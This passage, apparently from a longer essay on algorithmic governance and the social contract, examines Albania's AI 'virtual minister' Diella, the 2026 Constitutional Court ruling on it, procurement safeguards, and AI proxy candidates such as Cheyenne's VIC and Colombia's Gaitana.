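Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, come closer to saying that citizens cannot authorise an algorithm at all. They argue that a human being must take part in making a "non-delegable core" of decisions, which settle fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible effects, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully write down beforehand. A human official can bear responsibility for a bad decision and lose her job over it, but software cannot. In their view, having people write the software's rules does not solve this, because rules fail to anticipate these decisions.

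Choosing a chief of police could belong to this core, since it gives someone coercive power and calls for judgement. But juries decide whether defendants are guilty of serious crimes, and courts draw potential jurors at random, so no human being decides whose name is drawn. Engin and colleagues could reply that the draw only selects people, and that the jurors then take responsibility for the verdict. But the software in the referendum also only selects people, who can answer for what they do in office. Engin and colleagues also hold that authorisation is by its nature a relationship between human beings. That claim is very close to premise 7, so it cannot prove the premise without further argument.

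### Changing the terms of the vote

The remaining objection is narrower than premise 7. It is that the citizens chose once, with limited information, and then lost the power to revise their choice. Better terms for the referendum might avoid this.

Suppose the country votes every year on whether to keep the algorithm. This meets Slater's demand for regular authorisation and gives Locke's citizens a peaceful way to dismiss a government that betrays its trust. It does less than Rousseau's two votes, because citizens could not remove a bad minister without scrapping the whole scheme. And after fifteen years without campaigns, the country may have no parties and few people who have ever run for office, so voters might keep the software because they have nothing to replace it with. Engin and colleagues call this "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives". To preserve an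 alternative, the country might have to keep electing some officials, perhaps its local councils. With that addition and published reasons for each appointment, annual renewal meets the objection.

A citizens' veto would deal with the bad minister. A petition signed by 2% of voters might force a vote on any appointee. Rahwan points out that in ordinary governments citizens leave the details to others but can replace the key actors, and a veto would restore part of that power. It would still not let voters choose their officials. If they reject B and the software names somebody very like B, they can keep saying no without ever getting the auditor they want. They also cannot examine thousands of appointees, so the veto would mainly protect them in the most senior posts. Such safeguards can also weaken over time. Engin and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated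 debt notices. Officials gradually removed human review from it, and hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful. A veto also leaves the twenty-year term in place, so it does not meet the objection unless the country adds a renewal vote.

The term binds many people who had no vote in the referendum. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone votes from 18 until they die at 78, and that all age groups are the same size. After twenty years, a third of the electorate will have come of age since the referendum. If support was the same at every age, people who voted yes will make up exactly half of the electorate after ten years and only 40% by the end. Most of the new voters were children when the referendum was held. Hobbes says that a guardian can act for children, but that what he did counts as their own act only if they judge it reasonable once they can reason for themselves.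 An annual vote would let each of them make that judgment at 18.

No vote can include citizens who are not yet born. Engin and colleagues argue that a decision is not fully legitimate if it takes away future citizens' power to contest it. They also count those citizens' lack of consent against it. If lack of consent were enough to make a decision illegitimate, every constitution would be illegitimate. Nobody alive today had a say in the American constitution of 1787, but Americans can vote in elections and campaign to amend it. A country therefore owes the unborn a system that they can change. A scheme that really ends after twenty years is fairer to them than a permanent one, as long as people still know how to hold an election by then.

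The 40% who lost are living citizens who voted no. Hobbes says that a multitude becomes one person only if every member consents to the representative. Locke is less demanding and, when he discusses taxes, counts the majority's consent as each citizen's own. Rousseau requires unanimity only for the original contract. None of them would let people who have already joined a society escape a decision merely because they lost the vote. The losers have a better complaint, which is that the referendum takes away their chance to win the next vote for twenty years. Losers of an ordinary election keep that chance, and it is much of the reason majority rule is fair to them. Requiring a 75% majority would leave fewer people with this complaint but would not answer it. An annual renewal vote would answer it, because the losers could end the scheme by persuading just over one in six of the people who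 voted for it.

Renewal would not help a minority that the software always passed over and the majority always outvoted. Locke would protect its members by limiting what any government may do, since no majority can give officials arbitrary power over anyone. But under this scheme, the software also picks the judges who would have to enforce that limit.

The country could avoid much of this trouble if citizens went on electing the legislature and let software choose only officials whom the legislature can dismiss. Citizens would keep the vote that concerns Rawls and the lawful remedy that concerns Locke, and a new majority could repeal the scheme after any general election. The software's position would be roughly that of an adviser whom a mayor has assigned to hire department heads and can remove from that job.

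## Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and the job of cleaning up public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. The government said Diella would decide who won public contracts, which would hand a public power to a machine. But the head of the team that built Diella said it makes suggestions to officials, and in 2026 the country's Constitutional Court concluded that it was a tool and held no office. If they are right, Albania has given software a minister's title without giving it the power to award contracts.

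### From website assistant to minister

Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians request certificates and other government services. In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), Enio Kaso, director of AI at the National Agency for Information Society, recalls that his agency built the assistant and launched it without a name in late December 2023. The government's page on Diella gives its date of birth as 19 January 2025, according to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The assistant uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which the agency had to adapt because early models were inaccurate in Albanian. Since April 2025, users have been able to request documents such as marriage certificates and receive them within seconds with a digital seal. By September, the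 system had recorded 972,000 interactions and sealed 36,000 documents.

Awarding a contract requires a great deal of judgement, unlike issuing a marriage certificate, which depends almost entirely on whether the marriage is in the register. Prime Minister Edi Rama first suggested an AI minister, or even an AI prime minister, in August 2025, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* (2026). On 11 September he presented Diella to his Socialist Party as the minister who would take over public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts. He promised that procurement would become "100 percent free of corruption", according to Mondaq's *Albania Makes History With AI Cabinet Member* (2025). Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU has repeatedly named corruption as an obstacle.

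On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj signed decree 331, which appointed Rama prime minister. Its second article also made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" Diella. Decree 333, which appointed the rest of the cabinet on 15 September, repeated this. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the president's office explained that the article gave the prime minister a specific function, which the Socialists had proposed as winners of the May election. On this account, the decrees gave Diella no job. But the government's website calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", and Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the decrees as creating a virtual ministry headed by an AI.

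Voters had elected the Socialists three months before Rama floated the idea, so the election result can hardly count as their approval of it. The result did give Rama a prime minister's ordinary right to decide how his government works. That right may be enough to authorise new software, but it is much weaker support for creating a new kind of minister.

Later in September, the avatar addressed parliament from a screen, dressed in the folk costume of the Zadrima region. The speech, in WBUR's translation, said that constitutions have never been threatened by machines, only by the decisions of people in power. It described Diella as having no ambitions or personal interests and as helping human beings rather than replacing them. It also said that being called unconstitutional had hurt, although WBUR's presenter pointed out that the software cannot feel anything. Opposition deputies shouted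 at Rama as he stood at the lectern. The line about people in power was an odd defence, since Rama, the country's most powerful politician, had decided to create Diella and was legally responsible for running it.

The avatar's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha. In February 2026 she sued the cabinet, Rama, the agency and a state-owned company, and asked the court to suspend the virtual minister until it ruled, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). She says that her contract, which ended on 31 December 2025, covered only the assistant on e-Albania and that nobody asked her about a minister. A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit meaningless but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. The public could make a similar complaint. People who used Diella to get a certificate agreed to let it find a document for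 them, and the government can't infer from this whether they would trust it with a road-building contract.

### What the software does in a tender

Kaso and Mondaq describe a plan to use Diella at four stages of a tender. Suppose a ministry wants to buy 1,000 laptops for schools.

| Stage | Diella's planned task | How this could affect who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | Draft a description of what the ministry needs | If the draft asks for an unusual screen size, only one supplier may be able to bid |
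| Eligibility | Propose the conditions that bidders must meet | A minimum turnover of €5 million would exclude small firms |
| Price limit | Estimate the most that the ministry should pay | A very low limit might put off good suppliers, and a high one lets them overcharge |
| Documents | Check that each bid's papers are complete and valid | A firm without a current tax certificate drops out |

According to Mondaq, a human procurement expert reviews the software's recommendation at each stage before it becomes official. The four tasks do not include choosing between the remaining bids. Kaso said that responsibility always stays with the human who accepts a suggestion, which WBUR's presenter summarised by saying that a person would still make the final decision about who gets a contract.

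This is much less than Rama promised, but it could still give the software a large influence. If the ministry buys from the cheapest eligible bidder, the last step is just comparing prices. The important choices come earlier, when somebody decides what to buy and who can compete. If an expert approves the draft terms without noticing the strange screen size, a sentence Diella wrote has determined who gets the contract, even though the expert formally had the power to choose. The screening program that removed a candidate for city auditor from the ballot had a similar influence.

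It is less clear how far the plan has been carried out. In autumn 2025, Kaso was still describing four steps where his agency "plan[ned] to integrate AI", and Mondaq also described what Diella was intended to do. The mission statement that Java News quotes from the government's page covers better access to public services, the digitisation of state documents and the use of AI in the country's most important sectors, but does not mention tenders. In November 2026 the Constitutional Court described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, but the court was classifying the system, and its description does not show how many tenders Diella had handled. The certificates on e-Albania remain the best evidence of what Diella has done.

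In October 2025, Rama also announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, by which he meant an AI assistant for each Socialist member of parliament. The assistants were to record sessions, brief members on debates they had missed and suggest replies to opponents. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. They would advise legislators without voting for them, but would give the Socialists an advantage in debate if other parties' members had no such assistants.

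### Less discretion, or a human who always decides

The two parts of the government's defence are hard to reconcile. Rama argued that AI would reduce corruption, nepotism and conflicts of interest by limiting human discretion over tenders, according to Tirana Times. Kaso says a human always makes the decision. But an official who can overrule Diella at every stage keeps the discretion that Rama wanted to limit, and can still use it to favour relatives. If officials cannot overrule Diella, they lose that discretion, but a human no longer makes the decision.

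The planned audit trail could reconcile them. According to Mondaq, the system should make each procurement decision traceable. Suppose Diella recommends a limit of €500 per laptop and an official raises it to €600. He keeps his discretion, but he leaves a record, and an auditor can ask him why he made the change, which a corrupt official usually relies on nobody doing. Even moderately good recommendations would then be useful, because investigators could compare his decisions with them.

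For this to work, someone outside the government must be able and willing to read the records. The records also make it much easier to spot officials who depart from the recommendations than to find faults in the recommendations themselves. If an official accepts a biased draft, nothing in the file looks wrong. An official who fears that any change will look suspicious may even accept drafts he knows are poor, which turns the review meant to keep a person in charge into a formality.

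Diella's speech offered a simpler defence, that software has no relatives to enrich. That does remove one common motive for corruption, but it doesn't change the motives of the people who choose the software's data and write its instructions. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025, Rama joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". It would be unfair to treat the joke as a confession, but an opposition party would fear loyalty to the prime minister in a system that he is legally responsible for running. Wiener had the same fear about governing machines in general.

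### The investigation of the agency

The agency that built Diella is under investigation for an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a mid-September report by the Spanish news agency EFE. Rigging a tender means secretly choosing the winner in advance.

The EFE report describes an investigation and an alleged scheme, which means that the authorities suspect a crime but does not establish guilt. A conviction requires prosecutors to charge someone with a particular offence and a court to find the charge proved. In January 2026, the journalist Sula (2026) went further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling the virtual minister a smokescreen for a petty plan to embezzle money, though this accusation is not a court finding.

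Even a conviction would not show that Diella had been used to rig anything, since agency staff can take bribes over one contract and still write sound software under another. The case matters because the public has to trust the agency to build and maintain the system properly, and most citizens cannot check its work. If the agency's staff need as much oversight as the officials who use the system, it is a poor safeguard against corruption.

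Suppliers can also rig a tender that passes all four of Diella's checks. Suppose real competition would bring the price of a school laptop down to €420. Three suppliers agree beforehand to bid €480, €490 and €495 against a limit of €500, and to share the profits. The terms are fair, all three firms are eligible and their papers are in order, yet the ministry pays €60 too much for each laptop, or €60,000 for the whole order. Software could look for suspicious patterns across many tenders, such as the same three firms taking turns to win, but that is not one of the four tasks Kaso's agency planned.

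Past corruption could also affect the price limit. If ministries previously paid €500 for laptops because suppliers had rigged those tenders too, a program that learned from the old contracts would treat €500 as normal. Kaso told WBUR that the estimates would also draw on tax and customs systems. This is a sensible precaution, since a customs declaration showing that the importer paid €350 would reveal that something was wrong. But it works only if the agency that maintains the system connects the right records and keeps them accurate.

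### The case before the Constitutional Court

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of both decrees that concerned Diella. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the party's group in parliament, and the lawyer Marash Logu represented them. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) sets out the deputies' main arguments. They claimed that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. They also claimed that the president had upset the separation and balance of powers and broken the rules for appointing ministers.

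The court heard the case on 26 May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported that the decrees therefore stayed in force. The court published its reasons on 9 November. It had considered three ways the complaint could have come before it and found that none was available.

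One route was article 131 of the constitution, which lets the court review whether "normative" acts, those that set general and abstract rules, are constitutional (Radio Nacional, 2026). A law that required every prime minister to run a virtual ministry would be normative. The two decrees addressed only the newly appointed prime minister, and in the court's view they were not enough by themselves to create new powers, duties or structures. The court therefore could not review them by this route, whether or not they were constitutional.

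The deputies complained that the president had intruded on the powers of other institutions, which might have counted as a dispute between those institutions. The court held that a fifth of the deputies could bring such a dispute only if they identified a constitutional power of their own that someone had violated. The prime minister, whose powers the president had supposedly invaded, was unlikely to complain, since his own party had proposed the arrangement. On this point, the court decided only that these deputies could not raise the question, and left open whether the president had overstepped his powers.

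The court can also examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. To decide whether it could do so here, it had to determine what Diella is. It found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet or to any constitutional body. In passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a report by the state news agency ATSH, the court calls the virtual minister an AI program that has no physical form, does not represent a real person with legal capacity and has no rights of its own. The rules on who may hold office, and on which other jobs an office-holder must give up, therefore do not apply to it. Diella is not a ministry either, because a ministry has an organisation, property and legal responsibility for its acts.

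The court also described Diella as unable to act independently, in a passage about legal capacity. Diella can issue a certificate within seconds, but even very capable software lacks legal capacity because it cannot own property, make a contract in its own name or be sued.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

The deputies lost largely because the court agreed with them that Diella could not be a minister. The majority reasoned that software does not meet the definition of an office-holder, so the president had not appointed one and there was no appointment to review. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, so software cannot perform the function. They wanted the court to examine the substance of the complaint and would have struck down the provisions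 as unconstitutional.

The majority and the dissenters disagreed about how much the word "minister" matters. The majority held that the wording of the decrees could not turn a program into an official. The dissenters thought that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a political choice or a matter of image, because it conflicts with the laws that organise the cabinet and the state administration. The majority took the tidier approach of looking at who holds the power, and found that Rama does. But the dissenters were right that titles have effects. A company that loses a contract needs to know whom to blame, and a citizen who believes that a virtual minister awards the contracts may never think of blaming the prime minister. The government also cannot easily justify promoting Diella as an incorruptible minister while relying in court on the claim that Diella is not a minister.

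Another judge agreed with the result but not with the reasoning. Radio Nacional reports that, in this judge's separate opinion, the individual character of the decrees was reason enough to reject the case. In the judge's view, the majority should not have discussed disputes between institutions and the eligibility of office-holders, because the deputies had not asked it to. Courts may choose which legal rule applies to a request but may not change the request itself. The judge feared that the court might refuse to hear later claimants, because courts generally do not reopen a matter they have already decided. For instance, if another group brought a well-prepared challenge on eligibility, the government could argue that the court had settled the question in 2026, even though nobody had argued it properly in that case.

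### What the court settled about AI, and what it left open

ATV's October report, *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке*, stressed that the court had rejected the request because of the limits of its own jurisdiction and had not confirmed that Diella's appointment was lawful. The court did not rule on whether the president was entitled to put the provisions in his decrees, or on whether a government may present software to the public as a member of the cabinet. It also did not examine any particular tender.

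It did state some general principles. Public powers come from the constitution and the law, and they belong to the bodies and officials the law gives them to. Using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace such a power. When an official acts with the help of AI, that official or the body that holds the power remains responsible and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

The court also set conditions for using AI in public administration:

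- There must be a clear and foreseeable legal framework, especially where the results may affect people's rights, duties or legal interests.
- People and institutions must supervise the system.
- The state must protect personal data and the security of the system, and must prevent discrimination and algorithmic bias.
- Officials must be able to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data.

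The court made these remarks in a case it declined to examine, so their force in later cases may be open to argument. They would still help a losing bidder. Suppose an official excludes a small laptop supplier because Diella has flagged its genuine tax certificate as invalid. The official could not reply that the software had made the decision. The exclusion is his act or his ministry's, and the supplier can challenge it like any other mistake.

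The principles bear on whether Albania has broken the social contract by letting a machine exercise power that citizens never gave it. Legally it has not, because officials still hold the power over tenders. Premise 7, that citizens have not authorised an algorithm to make appointments, does not apply either, since officials award the contracts and choosing a supplier does not fill a public office. Machines that stand for election raise that issue more directly. But procurement experts could approve every recommendation without reading it, like the councillors who always took the top name on the list, and still satisfy the court's rule about who is responsible. The requirement of human supervision is presumably meant to prevent this, but it cannot ensure that the experts read the files.

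### Livermore on why buying things is political

In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor Michael Livermore ultimately rejects the argument that none of this matters much because buying laptops is a technical job, but he takes it seriously. Procurement seems to consist of matching bids to requirements by cost, quality and capacity, with no deep moral question involved. Albania also has a recognised problem with corruption in procurement, and Livermore puts the value of the contracts at more than a billion dollars a year. Automation therefore appears to offer large benefits with few drawbacks, and he accepts that Albania may be a case where relying more on algorithms is defensible.

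His objection starts from the view that in a liberal democracy, even elected leaders should meet resistance inside the state. Civil servants raise objections, judges block orders and administrators demand reasons, which slows down hasty or tyrannical uses of power. An algorithm carries out whatever its instructions require, so improving the software increases the danger by making it easier for a few people at the top to turn their wishes into acts of the whole state.

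Procurement contains friction too, because contract decisions give many scattered officials some power of their own. These officials can respond to pressure from their communities and form alliances that may one day challenge the government. Livermore contrasts steering a contract to a relative, which is plain corruption, with awarding contracts to an emerging community as part of its entry into political life. An algorithm may not be able to tell these apart. A governing coalition that locks in a system with apparently neutral criteria may remove a source of opposition along with favouritism.

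Corrupt officials could use this argument too. A mayor who gives contracts to his supporters can say that he is helping a neglected community. If a council has a good reason to favour some suppliers, it can usually write that openly into the criteria, for instance by giving extra points to firms from poor districts. Everyone can then see the preference and argue about it, and software can apply it. Livermore's point about patronage is therefore weaker in a country where secret deals are the main problem than in one where local officials mostly use their discretion honestly.

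His argument is more convincing about who writes the criteria. It is a political choice whether to buy the cheapest laptops or pay 10% more to keep a local firm in business. So is setting a turnover requirement that excludes new companies. When towns make these choices themselves, an opposition mayor can choose differently and show voters the result. But if one national system drafts the terms for every town, the government can influence all of them by changing a single template, and few people will notice.

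Livermore doubts that putting a person in the loop is enough to prevent this. He imagines a legion of isolated workers who click "approve" and keep only formal control. He wants to preserve institutions in which people argue with one another and sometimes refuse. He reserves the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support such institutions, and calls a state that has eliminated such institutions an "algoarchy", which is closer to what earlier sections call algocracy. Diella's planned safeguard is one expert's review at each stage. This would provide the friction that Livermore values if the expert could consult colleagues, send a draft back and explain her objection to a superior without fearing for her job, but not if she had forty drafts to approve by the end of the day.

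The same difference will determine how easily Albania could do without Diella. Legally it should be simple, because the provisions belong to decrees that appointed a particular prime minister and his cabinet. A new government could presumably leave them out of its own decrees, and the court expects officials to be able to suspend any such system when its data are at risk. But ministries whose experts had only clicked "approve" would no longer know how to do the work themselves, like the city council that no longer knew how to assess an auditor.

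## AI candidates for elected office

Albanians never voted on Diella, their government's virtual minister, but since 2018 people in several other countries have asked voters to elect an AI system. In each case a human proxy has run, or planned to run, and promised to act on the system's answers. Citizens can still vote for the AI system or for someone else, so this arrangement may seem to avoid the objection that appointment by algorithm frustrates their preferences.

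### Who can be a candidate

Few election laws mention AI. Most exclude software from office by requiring things only a human can have, such as citizenship or the right to vote. A Japanese mayor must be a citizen aged at least 25, and a US senator must be at least 30 and have been a citizen for nine years. News Letter Journal reports that Wyoming requires a "qualified elector", which Secretary of State Chuck Gray takes to mean a real person. Colombian law does not allow non-human candidates to register, according to Ynetnews' *AI enters politics*. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, which would presumably also bar it from public office.

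None of these rules governs how an elected official makes decisions. A mayor may follow her party, her husband or a horoscope, and voters can judge her for it. A ban on people serving as proxies for AI would have to distinguish a mayor who consults a chatbot from one who obeys it, which would be hard because both sign the same documents. Five campaigns used, or hoped to use, officials' freedom to choose how they decide.

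| Campaign | Candidate in law | Source of the system's positions | What the humans promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | City data and residents' requests | To let AI work out the city's policies | 4,013 votes (9.3%), third of three |
| Danish parliament, 2022 | None, because the party did not qualify | Texts by small Danish parties | To carry out the programme the AI produced | Not on the ballot |
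| Brighton Pavilion, UK, 2024 | Steve Endacott | Residents' suggestions, scored by volunteers | To vote in Parliament as the scores directed | 179 votes (0.3%) |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, US, 2024 | Victor Miller | ChatGPT, with data from Miller | To leave every decision to the chatbot | 327 votes (3.0%), fourth of six |
| Colombian Congress, 2026 | Two human registrants | Yes-or-no votes by an online community | To vote with the community's majority | Under 3,000 votes (less than 2%) |

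In 2018, supporters used a website to nominate Alisa, a chatbot built by the Russian company Yandex, for president of Russia. The ballot listed eight people but not Alisa, so nobody could vote for it. Some accounts of AI candidates wrongly say that it won a large share of the vote but lost to Vladimir Putin.

### Tama, Denmark and Brighton

Matsuda himself was the candidate in Tama, although his posters showed a robot's face and some reports treated the robot as the candidate. Japanese voters write a name on the ballot by hand, and his supporters had to write his. He argued that AI would help the city by listening to and evaluating residents' requests. He won about one vote in eleven, by far the largest share in the table, but this is weak evidence that all of those voters wanted an AI mayor. The incumbent won about 80% and there was only one other challenger, so Matsuda probably also attracted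 people who disliked both of them.

The Danish campaign was partly an artwork. A collective called Computer Lars founded the Synthetic Party and made a chatbot, Leader Lars, its leader. The chatbot drew on texts by small parties and was not presented as objective. The party hoped to speak for Danes who do not vote, and its programme included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than double the average wage. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to enter the election, but a few weeks beforehand it had collected about a dozen.

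Even with the signatures, the Synthetic Party's claim to represent non-voters would have been doubtful. People who start small parties care enough about politics to write manifestos, so their texts are weak evidence of what non-voters want. The Danish constitution also binds members of parliament only to their own convictions, not to instructions from their voters, so a member elected for the party could have ignored Leader Lars.

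Steve Endacott, a businessman, offered Brighton residents an AI version of himself called AI Steve. They could talk to it at any hour and suggest policies for volunteers to score. Endacott promised to vote for the policies the volunteers backed, even if he disagreed. The software mainly collected and summarised opinions while the volunteers made the choices, so a vote for AI Steve was more a vote for rule by volunteers than for rule by a machine.

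A similar British campaign shows how small such a group can be. In 2023 the lawyer Andrew Gray stood in a by-election in Selby and Ainsty, in Yorkshire, with a manifesto based on Polis, a program that finds patterns of agreement in people's responses to short statements. Gray, who also lost, collected up to 8,000 responses from only 275 people, in a constituency with tens of thousands of voters.

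### VIC in Cheyenne

Victor Miller went further than Endacott by promising to let software make the decisions. He used ChatGPT to build his candidate, VIC ("Virtual Integrated Citizen"). He would feed it the relevant data, and it alone would make decisions for the city, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Meet VIC, Wyoming’s First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* (2024). Miller, who called himself VIC's "meat avatar", would attend ceremonies while the chatbot decided which legislation to sign or veto, according to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*. He also told reporters that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155, but voters could not have learned from even an accurate score whether VIC would prioritize better roads or lower taxes.

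Wyoming's officials disagreed about what to do. In June 2024 Gray wrote to Cheyenne's city clerk, Kristina Jones, acknowledging that Miller was a qualified elector but saying that VIC was not, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming's First AI Candidate* (2024). Jones had already certified Miller's candidacy and refused to reverse her decision, as Wolfson reported in *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK* (2024). In a letter quoted by Wake Up Wyoming, she replied that Miller's statements calling the chatbot the true candidate "do not change my analysis". Jones was right that Miller's plans for the office did not affect whether he was old enough and registered to vote.

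The county clerk, Debra Lee, decided that the ballot would say "Victor Miller", so the county had no AI candidate. Wyoming may print the name by which a candidate is generally known, but Lee (2024), in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, ruled that Miller was not generally known as VIC. Miller had insisted in interviews that he and VIC were separate. He responded to the ruling by saying he would add letters to VIC's acronym until it spelled "VICTOR MILLER", according to Cowboy State Daily's *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won’t Be On Ballot* (2024).

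Lee wanted to avoid confusing voters, but her ruling could not entirely prevent it. Printing "VIC" on the ballot would have misled people about who would hold the office. But a resident who had missed the news would see only the name "Victor Miller" and might vote for him without knowing that his main offer was to act as a chatbot's proxy.

Miller came fourth in the primary on 20 August. Laramie County's *Election Summary Results Report* (2024), an unofficial count, gives him 327 of 11,036 votes. Ballotpedia's *Victor Miller* lists a total of 11,041 votes, but his share is 3.0% with either total. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, led with 57% and won the general election in November.

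### What happened when OpenAI closed the account

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opposes the use of its services for political decision-making. During the campaign it shut VIC down several times and banned Miller's account each time, according to Deseret News (2024), which cites *The Washington Post*. Within hours Miller would open another account, upload his information about Cheyenne and rebuild the bot.

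So OpenAI did more to stop VIC than the election officials, who left Miller on the ballot. Suppose he had won and OpenAI had closed his account the night before he had to sign or veto the city budget. He could have broken his promise by making the decision himself, or broken the company's rules again by opening a new account. Either way, a private company would have influenced how Cheyenne's mayor did his job, although voters had given it no role in the city's government.

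The speed of the repairs also raises doubt about what voters would have elected. VIC seems to have consisted largely of Miller's documents and instructions, which he could load into a commercial model. If he changed a document while rebuilding the bot, it might give different advice under the same name, and residents would have had no easy way to find out.

A supplier that supported the campaign could also have caused problems. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about four months into the term Miller was seeking. A chatbot mayor that relied on it would have had to switch to another model for the rest of the term, without anyone voting on the change. The new model might have been better, but cities don't usually change mayors a few months into a term.

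Miller has since worked on a custom-made system, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026). This should make him less dependent on OpenAI, but it also gives him more power over VIC. In 2024 he chose the data and a company maintained the model. If he now controls both, voters have more reason to ask how much of VIC's judgement is his.

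### Miller's second attempt

In May 2026 Miller tried to enter Wyoming's Republican primary for the US Senate under the name "Victor". According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026), Gray's office rejected the application because it did not meet the rules on ballot names. The office asked Miller to resubmit it and clarify that he was a qualified elector "rather than an AI bot", but he did not. On 29 May a federal court refused to intervene urgently, finding that he was unlikely to win his case.

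Miller continued the lawsuit. His complaint made 11 claims, according to *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026). He argued that people generally know him as Victor, that forcing him to add his surname was compelled speech, and that no other candidate had to confirm that they were a person. *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* (Wyoming Public Media, 2026) reports that Judge Alan Johnson dismissed the case on 22 September without prejudice, so Miller may file it again.

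Gray described his decision as keeping AI off the ballot, but Wyoming has not clearly banned the proxy arrangement. Miller's 19-year-old nephew, Landon, registered to run for Cheyenne's city council that same year after also promising to follow VIC. Maren Kallas won the seat in November, according to Shortgo's *Cheyenne election results* (2026). Miller told Wyoming Public Media that Gray could not exclude a candidate for his views. His argument would be stronger if a state rejected a properly completed application because the candidate promised to obey a chatbot.

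### An online majority in Colombia

Gaitana IA, a Colombian system, ran for an Indigenous seat in Congress on 8 March 2026. *‘Gaitana IA’* (Acosta, 2026) reports that it won under 3,000 votes, less than 2% of those cast for the seat. Its makers offered voters something closer to direct democracy than to VIC's judgement. If Congress were considering a 200-page bill, Gaitana would turn it into five infographics and show them to an online community of more than 10,000 people. It would sort their responses into yes and no, then vote with the majority. Redondo and one other person registered to occupy the seat on its behalf.

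Whoever prepares the infographics has a lot of influence. If a mining bill creates 500 jobs and pollutes a river, a summary that leads with the jobs may get a different answer from one that leads with the river. In this design, the software both writes the summaries and sorts the answers. If a member writes "yes, if the company pays to clean the river", somebody or something must decide whether to count that as a yes.

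The community's answers can also contradict one another, much as the majority's choices among three candidates for auditor formed a cycle. Suppose Congress can pay for a clinic only by raising taxes or borrowing, and three members of the community answer as follows.

| Member | Build the clinic? | Rule out higher taxes? | Rule out borrowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
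| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a workable plan. The first would borrow, the second would raise taxes and the third would do without the clinic. But each proposal has two votes out of three, so Gaitana would have to support building the clinic while opposing every way to fund it. A human legislator could notice the conflict and bargain over which demand to drop. Software could do this too, but it would then be making a political choice instead of counting votes. Redondo has acknowledged that the system needs to get better at combining diverse opinions and protecting data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*.

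The community also had more than three times as many members as Gaitana had voters, so many members must have voted for someone else or not voted for the seat, yet they would still have helped to instruct its representative. This might be good, since a legislator should listen to more than her own supporters. But members joined by choice, and a well-organised group could join in large numbers before an important vote.

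An AI faces fewer legal problems in leading a party than in holding office, because parties largely govern themselves. In September 2025 Japan's Path to Rebirth party, which had no seats in parliament, announced that an AI would become its leader. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who had won the contest to succeed the party's founder, said he would act as the AI's assistant. The AI would help decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources, but would not dictate its members' political activities. Members who disliked the result could leave the party more easily than residents of Cheyenne could leave their city.

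### Does a vote for the proxy authorise the machine?

Supporters can argue that an elected machine respects citizens' preferences because citizens chose it, which is a good answer to part of the complaint. If Miller had won a majority, nobody could have said that an algorithm had installed a mayor against the voters' wishes. Collins's supporters would have been outvoted, as the losing side is in any election. Miller was also open about his plan, unlike the possible robot in Asimov's "Evidence", who became mayor by convincing voters that he was human.

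The answer works less well for what happens after the election. Miller's voters wanted a mayor who would follow VIC, but they could legally elect only Miller. He would have had the power to sign or veto legislation, with only a campaign promise to follow VIC. Courts generally do not enforce such promises, so he could have stopped consulting VIC on his first day.

Miller could also have cheated without appearing to. Suppose the council votes to close a library that Miller wants to keep open. He asks VIC, which recommends signing the measure. He then uploads a report on child literacy and asks again, and VIC recommends a veto. Miller can truthfully say he followed its advice. Publishing every question, document and answer would make this trick easier to catch. Requiring someone else to prepare the documents would help more, but that person would then have some of the mayor's power.

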